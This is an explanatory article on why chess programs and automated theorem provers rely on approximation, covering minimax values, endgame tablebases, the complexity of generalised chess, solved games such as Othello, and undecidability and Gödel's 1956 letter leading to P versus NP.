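# Why AI systems approximate even when the rules are fully known: chess, theorem proving and the limits of computation

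## Knowing the rules without knowing the answers

Chess and formal mathematics are hard even though all their rules are written down. The rules of chess specify which moves are legal and when a game ends, and the rules of a formal logic specify which steps a proof may contain. These rules determine the correct answers, but finding those answers usually takes more computation than any machine can perform. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that play chess or search for proofs therefore rely on approximations: quick estimates of which side stands better, neural networks trained to pick out promising moves or proof steps, and simplified descriptions that omit most of the detail.

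A problem is fully specified when its rules and goal determine the correct answer, even if nobody has computed it. Chess is such a problem, and in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the engineer Claude Shannon (1950) chose it as a first test of mechanised thinking partly because its moves and its goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. A child can learn the rules in an afternoon, and in principle they are enough to determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer.

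The rules of chess determine which results each side can force from any given state. A state is a complete description of the game at one moment. Besides the positions of the pieces, Shannon's definition includes whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (castling depends on it), what the last move was (some pawn captures are legal only immediately), and how long the players have gone without a capture or a pawn move, since a long enough run without either makes a draw. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and every game must end. Shannon noted, drawing on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games, that every state therefore falls into exactly one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. This class is the state's minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. If White can checkmate on the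 next move, the value is a win for White, even if the person playing White overlooks it.

Shannon called this an existence theorem. Every position has a value, but there is no practical method for finding it in general. The value of the opening position was still unknown in December 2026, when *Black is OK. White has a problem* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the vast majority of games between chess programs end in draws, as do the vast majority of correspondence games in which people may consult those programs. The opening position is probably a draw, but the players in those games are also approximating, so no number of draws can rule out a winning line for White that none of them has looked for.

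A proof can occasionally establish a game's value without any search. Shannon imagined a version of chess in which players may pass. In that game White can at least draw. If White has a winning move at the start, White plays it. If White has none, White passes, and Black faces a mirror image of the same position, so Black has no winning move either. The argument does not identify any good moves, and it fails for real chess, where passing is illegal.

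### A game small enough to solve

The general method for finding minimax values is backward induction, and a very small game can illustrate the whole method. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A state is the number of counters left, viewed from the perspective of the player about to move.

Working backward from the end shows which player can force a win. With no counters left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. With one or two counters, the player takes them all and wins. With three, the player must leave one or two, so the opponent wins. With four, the player can win by taking one and leaving the opponent three.

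| Counters left | Counters the opponent may then face | Value for the player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | lost | none |
| 1 | 0 | won | take one |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | won | take two |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | lost | none |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | won | take one |
| 5 | 4 or 3 | won | take two |
| 6 | 5 or 4 | lost | none |

Let *v*(*n*) be the value for the player to move with *n* counters left, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Then *v*(0) = −1, *v*(1) = −*v*(0) = +1, and for every larger pile *v*(*n*) is the greater of −*v*(*n* − 1) and −*v*(*n* − 2). The minus signs are needed because each move passes the turn to the opponent, whose win is the player's loss. The method is the same for chess, except that it needs a third value, 0, for a draw.

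All possible continuations from a state make up its game tree, which branches at each move. The tree from four counters has five complete lines of play: 1-1-1-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-1, 2-1-1 and 2-2. Search means examining these continuations before choosing a move. A player who looks at both moves from four counters, then at the opponent's replies to each, is searching two moves deep.

The lost states in the table are the multiples of three, and a short argument extends this pattern to piles of any size. Taking one or two counters from a multiple of three never leaves another multiple of three, but from any other number a player can always leave one by taking the remainder after division by three. So a player who faces a multiple of three against a competent opponent will keep facing smaller ones, down to zero. Someone who knows this pattern doesn't need to search any of the 1,346,269 lines of play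 for a pile of thirty counters.

Some larger games have shortcuts of the same kind. In Nim, players remove any number of matches from one of several piles. The known test, which Shannon gave, is to write the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move has lost. Piles of one, two and three (01, 10 and 11) have two ones in each column, so whoever must move loses. An engineer with a rule like this can build a machine that plays perfectly, and Shannon mentioned that somebody had built one for Nim. Nobody has found such a shortcut for chess, and Shannon doubted that anyone would, given how arbitrary and complicated the game's rules are. That leaves backward induction over a tree with something like 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play.

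### A correct theory that nobody can use

By the 1980s, machine learning researchers had a name for this problem. In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) studied programs that learn from a single example. Such a program uses a domain theory, a set of rules and facts about its subject, to prove that the example belongs to a category. It then keeps only the features that the proof needed. Given an example of a box resting safely on an end table, the program proves that the box is lighter than the table, and generalises to any object whose volume times density is less than the table's weight. It ignores the box's colour because the proof didn't use it.

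All of this depends on being able to construct the proof. Mitchell and colleagues remarked that someone who has just heard the rules of chess knows, in principle, everything about the game, since even the optimal strategy follows deductively from them. Yet nobody would use those rules to prove that opening with the king's pawn leads to a win or a draw for White. They called this the intractable theory problem. Their second example was quantum physics, a fairly complete theory of matter that is of no use for deciding whether a box will crush a table. They distinguished this problem from two defects that an intractable theory does not have, incompleteness and inconsistency. A theory of the weather or the stock market is incomplete because it does not contain enough to prove the prediction, however long one computes. A theory with both a standard weight for end tables and a formula for computing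 weight may be inconsistent, giving two answers for one table.

The researchers observed that people cope by forming more abstract, roughly true theories, such as the maxim that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is under no threat. They left it to further research to determine how a program could construct such theories and judge when to trust them. Judging this is difficult because the maxim itself doesn't indicate the positions where it fails.

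*Integrated Analytic and Empirical Learning of Approximations for Intractable Theories* (Ellman, 1989) defines a theory as intractable relative to a context, which consists of the problems someone wants to solve and the time and memory available, measured in seconds and bytes. A method of predicting aircraft collisions from radar data may be tractable if the controller can wait a minute for the answer, but intractable if the controller needs it sooner. An exhaustive search of chess would eventually finish, but not within any time limit people are likely to have. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require, normally deals with how fast those requirements grow as problems get larger without end. Ellman's definition suits chess because people play it on one size of board.

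Ellman was careful to describe theories, not problems, as intractable. The obvious theory of chess takes far too much computation to use, but another theory might give the same answers with much less, just as the rule of three replaces the tree of the counter game. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that even a superintelligent AI will be unable to play provably perfect chess, because perfect play requires exhaustive search of a prohibitively large tree. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on the conjecture that there is no other way. Shannon made a milder form of the same conjecture when he doubted that there was a simple formula.

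Ellman defined a task that starts with an intractable theory, a set of solved examples, and targets for accuracy and efficiency. The goal is to find an approximate theory that meets the targets and still gives one definite answer to every problem the original covers. This last requirement rules out a program that merely memorises the examples. Ellman used the card game hearts to argue for including the intractable theory as an input. In the example, two students watch an expert play. Both know which cards are legal, but only one knows that the aim is to finish with a low score. We would expect that student to learn faster, even though neither student could prove that any of the expert's choices was optimal. Knowing the goal must therefore help in some way other than by supplying proofs.

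### Poe's mistake

An older argument about chess machines shows the value of the exact method, even though that method takes too much computation to carry out. *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path to Mystery Writing*, in Smithsonian Magazine, recounts that in the early 1770s Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a robed mechanical figure that seemed to play chess. It toured Europe and later passed to Johann Maelzel. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a human player was hiding in the cabinet, partly by arguing that no machine could play chess. Poe reasoned that wheels can carry out an algebraic calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no second move follows necessarily from the first, and the opponent's choices keep intervening.

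*Mechanical Turk (example)*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, credits Poe with noticing that possible moves multiply, which makes chess hard to compute, but calls his argument entirely wrong. The counter game shows why. With four counters left, a player who takes one doesn't need to predict the opponent's next move, because there is a winning reply to either choice. Every step of backward induction is as determinate as a step in algebra.

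Poe also argued in his Southern Literary Messenger essay that the automaton could not be a pure machine because it sometimes lost. A pure machine would always win, he reasoned, since beating every opponent requires no principle beyond those needed to win one game. Shannon dismissed this as a non sequitur, and for real machines it is. Poe was closer to the truth about a machine with unlimited computation, since one procedure does give perfect play against every opponent, though even a perfect player could not force a win if the opening position is a draw. But Poe didn't account for how much computation that procedure requires. When computation is limited, machines can play at many levels of strength, and one that wins occasionally is far easier to build than one that never loses.

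Arbital distinguishes an unbounded solution, a program that would solve the problem given unlimited computing power, from a bounded one, which runs on a real computer. Its companion page, *Unbounded analysis*, credits Shannon's paper with the unbounded solution to chess, 47 years before the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The unbounded solution was progress because someone who cannot say what program to run even on an infinitely fast computer does not yet understand what work the problem requires. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of a theorist who writes formulas about the "ideal goodness" of a move without specifying how to compute it. Trying to write the program would expose the gap, whereas backward induction can be written as a program. The exact method can also serve as a standard of comparison. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and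 Hutter (2011) use chess as a simple example of a problem whose optimal solution is known but must be approximated in practice, and they hold that such a gold standard is valuable even if nobody can implement it.

Computers still could not play perfect chess after those 47 years, however. Deep Blue beat the world champion without establishing whether the opening position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. Its builders had solved the problem Shannon turned to after ruling out perfect play, which was how to play a skilful game.

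### What stands in for the exact method

Instead of searching to the end, programs usually use an evaluation function, which quickly estimates how good a position is. The simplest method is to count pieces, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, so a player with a rook against a bishop is two points ahead. Current systems often use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. A value network estimates the final result from a given state. In a chess position, for example, it might give White an 80 per cent chance of winning. A policy network assigns probabilities to the possible next moves or proof steps, and might give one capture a probability of 50 per cent and most other moves almost none.

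*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) describes how approximation changes the problem a chess program solves. The "best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but a working program looks for the move that maximises an approximate evaluation function, and it can find that move and still be far from winning. In effect, the program plays a related game in which winning means getting a high estimate.

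*On Learning to Prove* (2019) treats theorem proving as a game of perfect information, like chess and Go, in which a player uses heuristics and learned patterns to manage the search space. It also notes that chess and Go have a very large but finite number of states, and that proving is much harder once statements involve "for all" and "there exists". But formal proof does better than chess on one of Simon's requirements for a well-structured problem, a mechanical test for any proposed solution. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean accepts a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, only if each step follows by the permitted rules. The guesses that led to the proof may have been as crude as counting pieces in chess, but the finished proof is no less correct. A chess program has no comparable check on the move it plays,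 so its answer is approximate as well as its search, except near the end of a game, where exact values can be computed.

When a learned network replaces known rules, nobody fully knows the laws of the resulting model. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a strong program may also contain trained parameters, stored openings and tables of endgame results. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) explains why what replaces the rules can be so much longer than the rules themselves. A short program may determine an output completely but need a lot of computation to produce it, and producing it with less computation can require a much longer description. An engineer can recompute an entry in an endgame table from the rules, but a network's parameters come from training. Its makers know the arithmetic exactly but cannot state which regularities in chess it corresponds to. *Multiparty Dynamics and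 Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes more generally how machine learning simplifies implicitly, often using clues that people would miss, and produces models that are hard to interpret.

The other meaning concerns simplified descriptions, including ones that a person wrote and fully understands. Suppose a player of the counter game records only whether the pile is large (three or more counters) or small. Taking one counter from a large pile leaves a large pile if there were five counters and a small one if there were three. The rules still determine what happens to the counters, but the current label and the move don't always determine the next label. There may therefore be no exact law for the label, whereas a network follows an exact law that people lack a readable statement of.

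## What it costs to solve a board game exactly

Shannon's figure of 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play comes from two rough averages. The player to move in a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, a number that Shannon took from the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's averages over master games. A move by White followed by a move by Black therefore gives about 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which Shannon rounded to 10<sup>3</sup>. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, so the number of possible games is about

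(10<sup>3</sup>)<sup>40</sup> = 10<sup>120</sup>.

The rounding makes little difference, since 900<sup>40</sup> is still about 10<sup>118</sup>. Shannon considered 40 pairs a cautious choice because people resign before checkmate, while a machine would have to follow every line to the end. He calculated that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move, but the division gives about 10<sup>106</sup> years.

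Chess has far fewer positions than games, because different orders of moves lead to the same position. White can bring out the king's knight and then the queen's knight, or the reverse, and if Black makes the same reply in between, the position is the same. After five moves by each player, there are about 69 trillion possible sequences of moves but only about 85 billion positions. In the counter game, the 1,346,269 lines of play from a pile of thirty pass through only 31 states.

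Shannon also considered a machine with a "dictionary" that lists the right move for every position. He put the number of entries at 64!/(32!(8!)<sup>2</sup>(2!)<sup>6</sup>), or roughly 10<sup>43</sup>. There are 64!/32! ways to place 32 different pieces on 64 squares, and the other divisors remove arrangements that differ only by swapping identical pieces. Kryukov points out in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* that this formula includes some illegal positions, such as those with pawns on the first row, and omits the legal positions that follow captures and promotions.

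Random sampling gives a better figure. According to *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021), the computer scientist John Tromp obtained an upper bound of 8.73 × 10<sup>45</sup> positions and then tested randomly generated positions for legality. Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* describes a sample of two million. For each position, Tromp and several helpers found either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does. The resulting estimate is about 4.8 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, one-eighteenth of the upper bound. Almost all of them would look bizarre to a chess player. There are fewer than 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> ways to arrange the pieces if no pawn has promoted, so well under one legal position in a million can arise without a promotion.

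A program that explores the game tree line by line and stores nothing about positions it has left needs very little memory, but it analyses the same position again every time another order of moves leads there, so its work depends on the number of possible games. If the program instead stores a value for each position, it analyses each one only once and its work depends on the number of positions, but it needs enough memory to hold the results. In chess, storing the values reduces the work by a factor of about 10<sup>75</sup>, but a machine that settled a billion billion positions every second would still need about 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> years, roughly a billion times the age of the universe.

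### Working backwards from checkmate

The standard way to fill in such a table is retrograde analysis, which applies backward induction to positions instead of lines of play. In the counter game a single pass is enough, because piles only get smaller. Chess pieces can move back and forth, so a program has to make repeated passes. It handles one combination of pieces at a time, such as king and rook against king:

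1. The program lists every arrangement of the pieces, with either side to move, and marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. From each lost position, it takes back every move that the opponent could have just made. Each position it reaches is a win for the player to move there, who can choose the move that leads to the lost position.
3. From each newly won position, it again takes back every possible last move. The positions it reaches are only candidates for being lost, because the player to move may have something better. The program checks all the moves from each candidate and marks it as lost only if every one of them gives the opponent a won position.
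4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until a pass marks nothing new. Neither side can force a win in the remaining positions, so they are draws.

Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on c8, and Black's king is in the corner on a8 (the letter gives the column and the number gives the row). Black is in checkmate. The rook must have come from one of the seven squares c1 to c7, so step 2 marks those seven positions as wins for White. In the position with the rook on c1, Black's king may have just moved to a8 from b8. It had no other legal move, so step 3 marks the position with the king on b8 as lost for Black. If the rook were on h1 instead, White could also checkmate a king on a8, but a king on b8 could move to c8 instead of a8, so that candidate has to wait for a later pass.

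Much of the work in each pass goes into checking candidates. Ronald de Man wrote the program behind the most widely used chess tables. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, posted on the TalkChess forum under the name syzygy, he describes a newer version that writes potential losses to temporary files and then verifies them.

A collection of these tables is called a tablebase. Programs have to build the tables with three pieces before those with four, because a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces. They also have to build tables without pawns before those with one pawn, because a promotion replaces a pawn with another piece. The tables usually omit the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which is part of the state because the fifty-move drawing rule depends on it. Kryukov explains that a table can still account for the rule without this count if it stores the distance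 to the next capture or pawn move.

Shannon mentions a device that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, long before computers, which played king and rook against a human's lone king and always forced checkmate. It chose moves by explicit rules, which are easy to write for that endgame. Retrograde analysis needs no such rules, so it works equally well for endgames that nobody understands.

### From seven pieces to eight

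Kryukov has counted the legal positions with up to eight pieces, including the kings. Positions that are mirror images of each other, or that differ only by an exchange of colours, count as one.

| Pieces on the board | Legal positions | Growth from one piece fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 797 times |
| 4 | 125,246,598 | 340 times |
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 207 times |
| 6 | 3.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 146 times |
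| 7 | 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 112 times |
| 8 | 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 90 times |

Tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, apart from the very few in which castling is still possible. *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement from the free chess website Lichess, reports that Bojun Guo generated de Man's version of the seven-piece tables in exactly five months. Guo used two machines, one with more than a terabyte of working memory. In one seven-piece position, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves, each a move by one player.

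The tables for eight pieces are only partly complete. Lichess' *Op1* describes a set that Marc Bourzutschky, a longtime researcher of chess endgames, produced and Niklas Fiekas helped put online in 2025. The set covers positions with at least one of what Bourzutschky and Fiekas call an opposing pair, a white pawn and a black pawn that face each other on the same column, however far apart. It has about 5.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> positions and takes up 63 TiB (about 69 terabytes). It leaves out lopsided endings in which one side has only a single pawn.

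The op1 positions can be solved without the rest of the eight-piece tables because only captures lead out of the set. Neither pawn in an opposing pair can get past the other, so neither can promote without a capture. If a different pawn promotes without capturing, the pair remains and the new position is still in op1. A capture leaves seven pieces, and the existing tables already contain the value of that position. Most eight-piece endings are not self-contained in this way. To solve king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and one pawn, a program needs 175 other eight-piece tables to cover every possible sequence of promotions. Assuming that pawns always become queens reduces the number to 8 but makes some values wrong, because occasionally only promotion to a lesser piece works.

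Op1 contains 1.3 per cent of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. A game starts with eight opposing pairs of pawns, and at least one pair often survives until only eight pieces are left. The ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov reached an ending of this type. Analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that Black's only drawing move was to retreat the bishop to the corner, and the op1 tables confirm it. The tables store the distance to the next capture, promotion or checkmate, so following them doesn't guarantee a win within the fifty-move limit. Lichess displays a warning where the limit might matter.

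In May 2026, syzygy announced that the new program could in principle build all the eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory and a lot of disk space. The complete set requires 2,520 tables and would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes, about twenty to thirty times as much as op1. De Man's computer built the table for four knights against two rooks in under six hours, but that table is 48 times smaller than the largest ones because so many of its pieces are identical.

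Another programmer, Koistinen (2026), estimated in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* that a system with 150 large hard disks could compute all the eight-piece tables in about three years. De Man replied that this was far too optimistic. At a month per table, a single machine would need over sixty years for the 792 tables with exactly one pawn. A third contributor to the discussion suggested that a sponsor could finish the job within a year with about a hundred machines, for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Solving eight-piece endgames therefore seems to depend on money and organisation.

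The same exchange shows that an exact method can still produce errors. De Man's results for four knights against two rooks matched Bourzutschky's. For five knights against a queen, Bourzutschky had found 99,652,226,474 positions in which White, to move, wins. De Man found 459 fewer, although the two agreed on the number of legal positions. At least one of the two tables must contain mistakes, which only a second, independent computation revealed.

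The growth factor cannot stay at 90 all the way to 32 pieces. Multiplying the eight-piece count by 90 another 24 times gives over 10<sup>63</sup> positions, far more than Tromp's estimate for the entire game. The factor must keep falling and eventually drop below one. With all 32 pieces on the board there have been no captures, so all eight opposing pairs of pawns are still in place and no pawn has promoted, which excludes almost all the positions in Tromp's count. Even so, the whole game has about 10<sup>28</sup> times as many positions as the eight-piece set, equivalent to about fourteen more steps as large as the one from seven pieces to eight. Computing power and storage would have to double about 93 times to make up the difference. De Man's estimate for the eight-piece tables is about 0.4 bits per position. At that rate, a memory for the whole game that used one silicon atom per bit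 would still weigh more than the Earth's atmosphere.

### Chess on larger boards

A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a game hard. Aviezri Fraenkel (2006) showed that Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, but the binary test solves them easily. Fraenkel thought it unlikely that chess also has an easy strategy that nobody has found, partly because of a theorem about larger chessboards that he and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981.

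The theorem uses the standard distinction between efficient and inefficient methods. Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, *n*, and inefficient if its running time grows exponentially, like 2<sup>*n*</sup> (Aaronson 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*). Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method, for example, takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. For games, Fraenkel measures size by the most succinct description of the input, so a Nim pile of a million matches has a size of about seven digits. By this measure, exploring every line of play takes exponential time, whereas the binary test takes polynomial time.

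Fraenkel and Lichtenstein considered chess on *n* × *n* boards, where the number of pieces grows with the board and there is no fifty-move rule. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete.

First, the problem is in EXPTIME, the class of problems that some program can solve in exponential time (at most 2<sup>*p*(*n*)</sup> steps, for some polynomial *p*). Retrograde analysis is such a program. A square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possibilities. Ignoring details such as castling, an *n* × *n* board therefore has at most 2 × 13<sup>*n*<sup>2</sup></sup> positions, and marking them all takes time exponential in *n*.

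Second, the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in EXPTIME. Each problem in the class has an efficient procedure that turns any of its questions into a chess position where White can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. An efficient method for chess on boards of every size would therefore solve every problem in EXPTIME efficiently.

Some problems in EXPTIME are known to have no efficient method. Consider a program D that takes the text of another program as input, runs that program on its own text for up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, where *n* is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite answer. Suppose an efficient program E always gave the same answers as D. Adding enough blank characters to E's text would ensure that E finishes within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps on that text, so D would return the opposite of E's answer. This contradicts the assumption, so no efficient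 program does what D does. The hardness of generalised chess is therefore proven, whereas most of the cryptography on the internet relies on a conjecture that factoring large numbers is hard.

This result depends on omitting the fifty-move rule. With a similar limit on larger boards, the length of a game would grow only polynomially with the size of the board, and a program could search the whole tree with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem would then no longer rule out an efficient method.

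A more serious objection is that the theorem describes only how computing time grows with the size of the board. The ordinary 8 × 8 board has a fixed number of positions, so retrograde analysis would finish in a fixed number of steps, and a program could then look up every move. In complexity theory, this means perfect play takes constant time, although the constant for retrograde analysis is at least as large as the number of positions in the table. The theorem would hold even if a one-page formula gave perfect play on the 8 × 8 board, provided that the formula failed on larger boards.

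The theorem rules out an efficient rule for chess on boards of every size, like the one Nim has for piles of every size. A shortcut for ordinary chess would have to depend on something specific to the 8 × 8 board or to the positions that can arise from the usual starting position. That makes Shannon's doubt about a simple formula more plausible, but it doesn't prove him right. Estimates of the computation needed to solve ordinary chess still have to rely on counts of positions and experience with other games.

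### Solving a game without examining all of it

Researchers have solved several games that are too large for a complete table. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the opening position without a strategy for achieving it. A weak solution also provides a strategy that achieves this value from the start, using a reasonable amount of computation. A strong solution gives the value of every position that can arise. The seven-piece tables amount to a strong solution of the last part of chess, but chess as a whole doesn't yet have even an ultra-weak solution.

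Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has roughly the square root of the number of positions in chess. Hiroki Takizawa weakly solved Othello in 2023 and found that it is also a draw. Othello has about 10<sup>28</sup> positions and 10<sup>58</sup> possible games.

A weak solution can be much smaller than the full game tree because it needs only one good move for the winning player in each position, though it must cover every reply by the opponent. In the counter game with a pile of thirty, the player who moves second can win by always leaving a multiple of three. The first player chooses between two moves ten times, and each choice has one planned reply, so the proof covers 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 lines instead of 1,346,269, which is close to the square root of the full number. Alpha-beta pruning,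 a way of skipping moves that cannot affect the result, can achieve the same reduction. According to *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024), if each position has *b* moves and the game lasts *d* half-moves, a program that always tries the best move first examines about *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> positions, compared with *b*<sup>*d*</sup> lines in the full tree.

For chess this would reduce Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> to about 10<sup>60</sup>. That is still more than the number of legal positions, so this reduction on its own doesn't make searching the tree less work than filling in a table. Any further reduction has to come from recognising positions the search has already settled. The estimate also assumes that the program tries the best move first, and a program that could always do so would already play perfectly.

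Othello shows how much good guesses about the best move can reduce the search. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares still empty and used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the value of each. Takizawa then chose 2,587 whose predicted values, if all correct, would prove that the opening position is a draw. Checking these predictions meant solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and all of the predictions were correct. The computation searched about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions, or one for every six or seven billion in the game. As with guesses in formal theorem proving, Edax's estimates only determined where to search, so a bad estimate could waste time but could not make the result wrong.

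The proof had to cover even positions where one side already seemed to have a clear advantage. Takizawa found that much of the computation went into these positions, and some took a long time to settle.

In Othello, the number of positions searched was roughly the total number of positions raised to the power 0.65. The same exponent would give about 10<sup>29</sup> for chess, or tens of billions of times the work that Othello required. If searching the square root of the number of positions were enough, chess would take about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, or some fifteen thousand times the work. One game is very weak evidence for either exponent, and chess could turn out to be easier or harder. If White has a forced win, it might be short, since Shannon's 40 moves is only the typical length of a game between people. If the opening position is a draw, a proof needs a safe strategy for each side, and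 some lines could run for hundreds of moves, as in the seven-piece tables. Takizawa speculates that chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but adds that this might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

A weak solution would also leave most positions unsolved. Takizawa's Othello program never loses from the opening position, but if its opponent blunders, it may only draw when it could have won. Takizawa therefore defines a semi-strong solution, which gives the value of every position that can arise when at least one player makes no mistakes. For Connect Four, this set is thousands of times smaller than the set a strong solution must cover. But in most games between people, both players make mistakes. A semi-strong solution of chess would not have to include the positions they reach after that, so a program analysing one of them would have to search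 from there or rely on an estimate.

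## What it costs to find a proof

Searching for a formal proof resembles playing a board game without an opponent. Each state consists of the available assumptions and the statements still to be proved. Each move applies a permitted rule, and the game ends when nothing remains to prove. As in chess, the possibilities multiply. If 50 steps are applicable at each of 20 stages, there are 50<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>34</sup>, candidate proofs. A machine that tried a billion billion every second would take about 300 million years to try them all.

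Checking one candidate means confirming that a rule permits each of its 20 steps. The time this takes is roughly proportional to the length of the proof, although some steps hide a calculation and take longer. Adding a twenty-first step gives the checker one more step to confirm but multiplies the number of candidates by 50. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and an unreleased version of the AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, they needed six weeks to produce the 17 million lines of formal proof, and volunteers checked them within about a day.

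Proofs are simpler than chess in one respect, because there is no opponent. A proof needs only one successful series of steps, while a plan for winning a game must answer every possible reply. That is why the plan for thirty counters covered 1,024 lines of play.

In other respects, formal mathematics is harder to search than chess. A chess game has to end, but a proof can have any length. The number of possible moves at a single stage can also be infinite. Suppose someone wants to prove by induction that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always a perfect square. Knowing only that the sum so far is some perfect square isn't enough to show that adding the next odd number gives another one. The proof works if the claim is strengthened to say that the sum is exactly *n*<sup>2</sup>, because *n*<sup>2</sup> + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. The rules allow induction on any claim and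 don't indicate which one to try, so assuming fifty moves per stage understates the difficulty.

### Searches that may never end

A program can still find a proof of any statement that has one. It lists all strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a proof of the statement, and stops when it finds one. If the statement has no proof, the program runs forever, and someone watching it can't tell whether a proof is still to come.

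In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no procedure can determine, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), whether it has a proof. The blog post *godels lost letter* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Turing says he will show that no machine can eventually give the right answer for every formula. The same limit applies to the axiom systems mathematicians use for arithmetic and set theory.

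No program can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. The argument is similar to the one about program D in the previous section, but without the time limit. Suppose such a program, P, existed. For any program, someone could write the statement that it eventually stops. If it does stop, the record of its run supplies a proof. If it never stops, the statement has no proof, assuming the axioms don't prove falsehoods of this kind. P could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops. But a programmer could then write a program that applies P to the statement that this very program stops, and that runs forever if P reports a proof and stops if P reports none. P would be wrong about that program, so P cannot exist.

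It follows that some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation. If every statement had one or the other, a program could alternate between searching for each and would always finish. Kurt Gödel had already established this incompleteness in 1931.

There is also no computable limit on how long a theorem's shortest proof can be. In chess, a player with a forced win never needs more moves than there are positions. If a similar formula gave the maximum length of the shortest proof for any theorem with *n* symbols, a program could search every proof up to that length and, if it found none, report that the statement has no proof. No program can decide provability this way for every statement. So for any computable formula, however fast it grows, some theorem's shortest proof is longer than the length the formula gives.

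### A letter about short proofs

People have no use for a proof too long to write down, so a more practical problem is to look for proofs up to a fixed length. This problem is decidable because there are only finitely many strings to try. In a letter of March 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel asked how fast φ(*n*) grows, where φ(*n*) is the number of steps the best possible machine needs to determine whether the hardest formula has a proof of *n* symbols.

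Gödel wrote that if the number of steps needed to search for a proof of length *n* grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*<sup>2</sup>, machines could replace all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except formulating the axioms. A mathematician would choose a very large *n* and run the machine. If it found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

Gödel considered this entirely possible. With two symbols there are *N* = 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of length *n*, so a machine that needed about *n* steps would reduce the work from *N* to log *N*. Mathematicians already knew of calculations with savings that large, and Gödel wondered whether primality testing was another. A polynomial-time test published in 2002 showed that it was. Gödel also observed that the only known lower limit on φ(*n*) was proportional to *n*. That is far below the 2<sup>*n*</sup>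 strings that a naive search has to try. His letter gave no proof of the limit, but Buss (1995) proved it in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*.

The letter became known only around 1989. By then other researchers had arrived at the same problem independently. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that Gödel's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

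### P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. The route is a certificate that a trip of that length exists, since anyone can add up the distances, but it doesn't show that no trip is shorter. Researchers needed another fourteen months to prove that, and the full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

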